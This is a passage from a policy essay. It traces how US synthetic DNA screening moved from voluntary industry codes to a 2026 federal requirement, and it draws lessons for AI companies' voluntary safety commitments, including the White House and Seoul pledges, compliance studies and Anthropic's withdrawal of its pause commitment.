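An interagency group took up the question in June 2007 and chose voluntary guidelines. Officials worried that binding rules would hamper research and disadvantage American suppliers against foreign ones, and they thought regulation unsuitable for a technology changing so quickly. Voluntary guidance also required no new regulatory system. The draft appeared on 27 November 2009, eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol, and the final version followed in October 2010.

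The guidance covered double-stranded DNA but not oligonucleotides. It was in some respects weaker than the industry's own codes, because companies only had to look for sequences that matched a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else. Participants at a scientific workshop in January 2010 objected that this would miss dangerous organisms that were not on the official lists, such as the SARS virus. One warned that official approval of the weaker method would lead companies to lower their standards to match. The IGSC does not seem to have done so. Its 2017 protocol went beyond the American list and kept human review for ambiguous cases. The officials also declined to add an appeals process for customers whose orders failed screening, an issue Sri Kosuri had raised on the wiki, because companies could already refuse an order for many reasons.

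The signatories of the open letter had predicted that voluntary measures would be ineffectual and would prevent legislation. Oye supports the second prediction. He writes that the companies' united response "appears to have had the effect of defusing urgent calls for regulation", and the managers in his account said openly that this was one of their reasons for complying. But on his account the measures reduced the pressure for a law because the major companies were following them, which counts against the prediction that they would be ineffectual.

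But self-governance cannot explain the whole delay. The advisory board reported that scientists did not agree on how to define the sequences companies should look for, so a law would have been hard to write in 2007. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 in the four years after 2022, including reports, letters and bills. They attribute the increase to the pandemic, advances in AI, national security concerns and industry support. For much of the time before the increase, neither Congress nor the White House seems to have been interested in screening.

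Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University welcomed the 2010 guidance and argued against stricter oversight. But in 2021 she testified for a Maryland bill that would have required suppliers to be certified, with fines of up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council opposed it, partly because it said screening needed federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws, though no federal regulation existed at the time. The bill's sponsors withdrew it before a vote. In 2022 California passed a purchasing law that requires its state university system to buy from suppliers with safeguards and to consider using the IGSC's criteria. In this case a voluntary code made legislation easier because it gave legislators a standard to point to.

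### Federal money as the enforcer

The first national requirement came from AI policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a screening framework, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced the following April in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they were screening orders. The agencies responsible for standards and stress tests had not produced them when President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025.

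On 5 May 2025 Trump signed a new order that told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to plan for extending screening beyond federally funded research. They missed the deadline by 15 months, a delay that voluntary rules did not cause. Epstein and colleagues found that, in the meantime, some researchers thought the government's voluntary guidance of 2023 was back in force and others thought it had lapsed.

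The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory) from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a verified screening system, which would cover an order as short as the *Guardian*'s. They must also confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

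This policy is very close to the boycott proposed in the white paper, but it comes almost 21 years after the proposed date and has a government to enforce it. It also fills gaps that people had pointed out on the wiki. Natalie Kuldell had asked who would define best practice, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now do so. NIST will also test suppliers and their screening systems, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The wiki had left open whether the boycotters bought enough DNA to matter. Federal grantees do, since the 2015 report found that they and federal contractors made up a very large percentage of American customers for double-stranded DNA.

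Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Gronvall pointed out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use.

The policy also does not cover privately funded laboratories and their suppliers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 per cent of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Officials acknowledge in the policy's preamble that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, as Maurer complained in 2006. NTI expects the policy to reduce the advantage of skipping safeguards but not remove it, because a company that sells only to private customers still has little reason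 to pay for screening.

That competition helps to explain why companies that once organised to prevent bad regulation now ask for a law. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA synthesis firms and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening. FAI, one of the letter's organisers, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already screen would gain from a law that made their rivals pay for screening too, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the largest suppliers.

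As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law requiring companies to screen DNA orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January that would cover every company selling synthetic DNA in the United States. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026).

The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. The proposal would cover all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the European Union, with audits by member states and penalties of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Britain published detailed guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary.

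## What the episode implies for AI companies' voluntary commitments

AI companies began making public safety promises to governments in 2023, before any law required them to. The Berkeley plan and the twenty years of DNA screening that followed suggest six questions to ask about such promises.

1. Who wrote it? The Berkeley organisers consulted mostly people in their own field.
2. Which harms does it cover? The white paper dealt with misuse and risky experiments but not with farmers' livelihoods.
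3. Whom does it bind, and by when? The white paper placed duties on undefined "members", and the draft declaration dropped the boycott's deadline.
4. Who checks? In 2006 nobody had a way to test whether a company screened its orders.
5. What does a breach cost? A gene-synthesis company that skipped screening saved money, and its customers could not tell.
6. Does law follow? For DNA screening in the United States it took about 20 years, and then only for federally funded buyers.

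Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* examines six precedents for AI, including Szilard's campaign, Asilomar and the synthetic biologists' effort. Loke judges the synthetic biologists unsuccessful and notes that they had no support from gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers, with the power to admit or exclude participants. The study is mainly about what makes self-governance start, and Loke warns that six cases, many of them from biology, are few to generalise from. The point about gatekeepers still matters for AI, because a government that only invites companies to make promises is not acting as a gatekeeper.

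### Who wrote the promises and which harms they cover

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to eight commitments. Nine more had joined by July 2024. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, label AI-generated content, and protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names 20 governments the administration consulted about the text. It also mentions a meeting that month with consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, but only to discuss AI's risks, so it is unclear whether they had any say in the commitments.

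In May 2024 sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf agreed to a more demanding set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", civil society and the public were involved, so a company could meet this commitment by reporting that they were not.

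Scientists who use AI to design proteins wrote a third set of voluntary commitments for themselves after a meeting in Seattle in 2023. More than 170 research leaders signed it the next year, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. They agreed to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that follow industry-standard screening, and to report concerning research practices. These commitments closely resemble the white paper's boycott and the duty to report that the 2006 declaration dropped. George Church again joined the debate with *Protein design meets biosecurity* (Baker and Church, 2024), which favoured screening and logging every synthesised sequence and warned that overly restrictive AI regulation could hinder the field.

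Critics had already accused AI researchers of repeating the 1975 Asilomar conference. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, gathered researchers at Asilomar to agree on a list of AI principles. *Getting democracy wrong* argues that this process restricted public engagement and strengthened industry's control over AI governance. The open letter's signatories made roughly the same criticism of the 2006 Berkeley meeting.

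The White House commitments cover the widest range of harms, from biological weapons to bias, privacy and fraud, while the Seoul frameworks deal only with severe risks. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf objects to this emphasis on severe risks. She argues that Anthropic's policy was always too concerned with future catastrophes and too little with harm from existing systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The objection is fair, but it is very hard to say what would count as breaking broad promises like the White House commitments to "protecting children" and "advancing privacy".

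### Whom they bind, and by when

The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so, read literally, they exempted every product the companies were selling. The version for companies that joined in September covered models more powerful than each company's own best. Neither version set deadlines for particular measures, and both were to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

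The Seoul commitments did require companies to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count twelve companies that had adopted such frameworks by March 2026. But Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name Zhipu.ai, still had not published one in the summer of 2026, and there is no sign that it faced any consequences for missing the deadline.

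The protein designers' pledge binds individuals by name, which solves the problem of undefined "members". Its signatories can revise it "as needed", according to *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*. The policy article *AI and biosecurity (2024)* called the pledge a "crucial first step". It is probably a step, but most people who could misuse a protein-design tool will never sign it. Roger Brent made the same complaint about synthetic biology in 2006.

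### Who checks

The White House created no way to monitor the commitments it had announced. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of compliance in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two scorers worked independently and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

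The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had joined last, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited the commitments. If so, the scores are weak evidence that the commitments changed what companies did.

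Every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Carl Shapiro's model of reputation would predict this pattern, since customers notice what an AI model can do but not how well its maker guards it. However, some companies that scored zero may protect their weights well without saying so, since they had not promised to publish their security measures and too much detail would help thieves. The scoring was generous in other places. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

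The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) measures how safe companies' practices are by an absolute standard, regardless of what the companies have promised. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute averaged the grades.

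| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Signed at Seoul, May 2024 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Yes (Google) | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Yes | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No | D- | D- |
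| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Yes | F | F |

Whether a company signed at Seoul is a poor guide to the quality of its framework two years later. Mistral and Z.ai signed and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, yet Mistral has the same failing grade as DeepSeek, and Z.ai has the same grade as Alibaba. OpenAI met most of its White House commitments but earned only a C, so either the commitments were undemanding or the reviewers were strict.

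Both may be true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers build in the safety controls. That may account for some of the low grades, but it does not explain why the reviewers were still asking Mistral to publish a full safety framework, as it had promised at Seoul.

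Companies have also been slow to give outsiders access to their systems. Four leading developers agreed at a British summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from the following April that three of them had not yet given the British government's testers the promised access. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity (2026)*, which rates several systems of AI governance on six dimensions, finds that the companies' voluntary commitments fail on four and are strained on two. It describes self-reporting as their only accountability mechanism. That is right for most promises but slightly overstated, since Anthropic has a third party review its compliance with its main procedures every year.

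### What a breach costs

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement the safeguards in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive added that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

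Many people had taken Anthropic's commitment as binding, and the company failed to correct them. Williams and Freund found, however, that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the second version widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it better than leaving in place a promise the company would not have honoured. A company that must pause when its model reaches a certain level has a reason not to admit that the model has reached it. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months. It still decides what to redact, and outside experts must review a report only in narrow circumstances.

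Their argument is persuasive as a defence of candour, but it also implies that nobody should have relied on the original promise. The promise was most likely to fail when competition was fiercest, which is when a pause would have mattered. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause, and that some companies made theirs depend on what competitors do. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages companies to loosen them further. The two largest gene makers withdrew their weaker standard in 2009, but Anthropic has not restored its pause commitment. The difference is probably largely because screening lost the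 gene makers few sales, while a pause could lose an AI company its place among the leaders.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation. Some signatories have competing interests, among them a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company, but this does not affect whether the central charge is right. Anthropic replies that less careful companies would lead if it fell behind, but every company in a race can give that reply.

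The next day Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised a record sum of more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nobody can know what investors would have paid if the company had kept its pause commitment. If a reputation for safety commands a premium, as Shapiro's model assumes, dropping the pledge did not visibly destroy that premium.

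### Whether law follows

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they can exist before a law does and later provide its content. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes how the biologists' promise at Asilomar became something like a binding declaration once the National Institutes of Health adopted it.

AI companies' frameworks have followed a similar path in less than three years. Anthropic says the principles behind them informed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund also call the frameworks a foundation for all three. SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the European code provides for safety and security reports. Legislators would have found it harder to write these rules in 2023, before any company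 had tried to produce such documents. Anthropic also says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. It began using them in May 2025, before any of these rules applied to it.

But legislators can leave out the demanding parts of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic, the new rules require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. That is much easier than promising to pause. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply, and the rules did not stop it from dropping its pause commitment. The US guidance on DNA screening was likewise weaker in some respects than the industry's codes.

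The open letter's signatories predicted that voluntary measures would keep legislation away. The White House promised in July 2023 to pursue a bipartisan law, and more than three years later Anthropic's chief executive was still asking Congress for one. The lack of a law is hard to blame on the commitments, because the administration that obtained them lost power and its successor cared more about competitiveness.

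### Where the comparison fails

In 2006, academics mostly asked the companies that sold them DNA to act. AI companies make promises about their own products, so they can keep those promises without a boycott or anyone else's cooperation. But they also bear the whole cost of doing so, and no outside buyers are ready to boycott them if they don't. The codes that gene synthesis companies adopted in 2009 are therefore a closer precedent than the Berkeley plan.

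Like the scientists at Berkeley, the protein designers promise to be careful customers. The US government will soon enforce much of that promise for those with federal life sciences funding.

Anthropic's managers and investors have far more money to lose from restraint than the Berkeley organisers did. Some of those organisers had founded start-ups, which their critics thought disqualified them, but Anthropic's share sale alone raised more than $81 billion. The money at stake may also explain why AI companies' promises are now conditional. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but the Future of Life Institute notes that no company offered to move first. A pause would need several companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, to stop together on terms they could verify, and nobody has defined what would trigger it.

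Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, whereas DNA synthesis had no regulator with comparable powers in 2006. The code of practice remains voluntary, but a company that declines to sign it still has to obey the Act. Where the Act applies, the Commission can check a company's conduct and fine it for breaches. Companies can withdraw promises that go beyond the Act, such as a pledge to pause while competitors continue, as easily as before.

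The other large difference is that some heads of AI companies want legislation. Keasling was wary of regulation in 2006, and DNA companies took years to ask for it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry 2026) describes a chilly reception outside his company. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was using the law to serve itself.

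Sacks had been more specific in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for the most advanced companies. He objected to its threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, which he thought would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley as computing grew.

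That is a reasonable objection to a number, and Congress could raise it, but it does not show that the whole request is self-serving, because outside testing and a power to block training would bind Anthropic too. Williams and Freund had argued in March that a company that blames competition for its weaker promises should campaign for rules that bind its competitors. Sacks suspects a company of trying to write the law. That worry is easier to address than the open letter signatories' suspicion that scientists were trying to avoid regulation, because legislators can amend a company's draft before they pass it.
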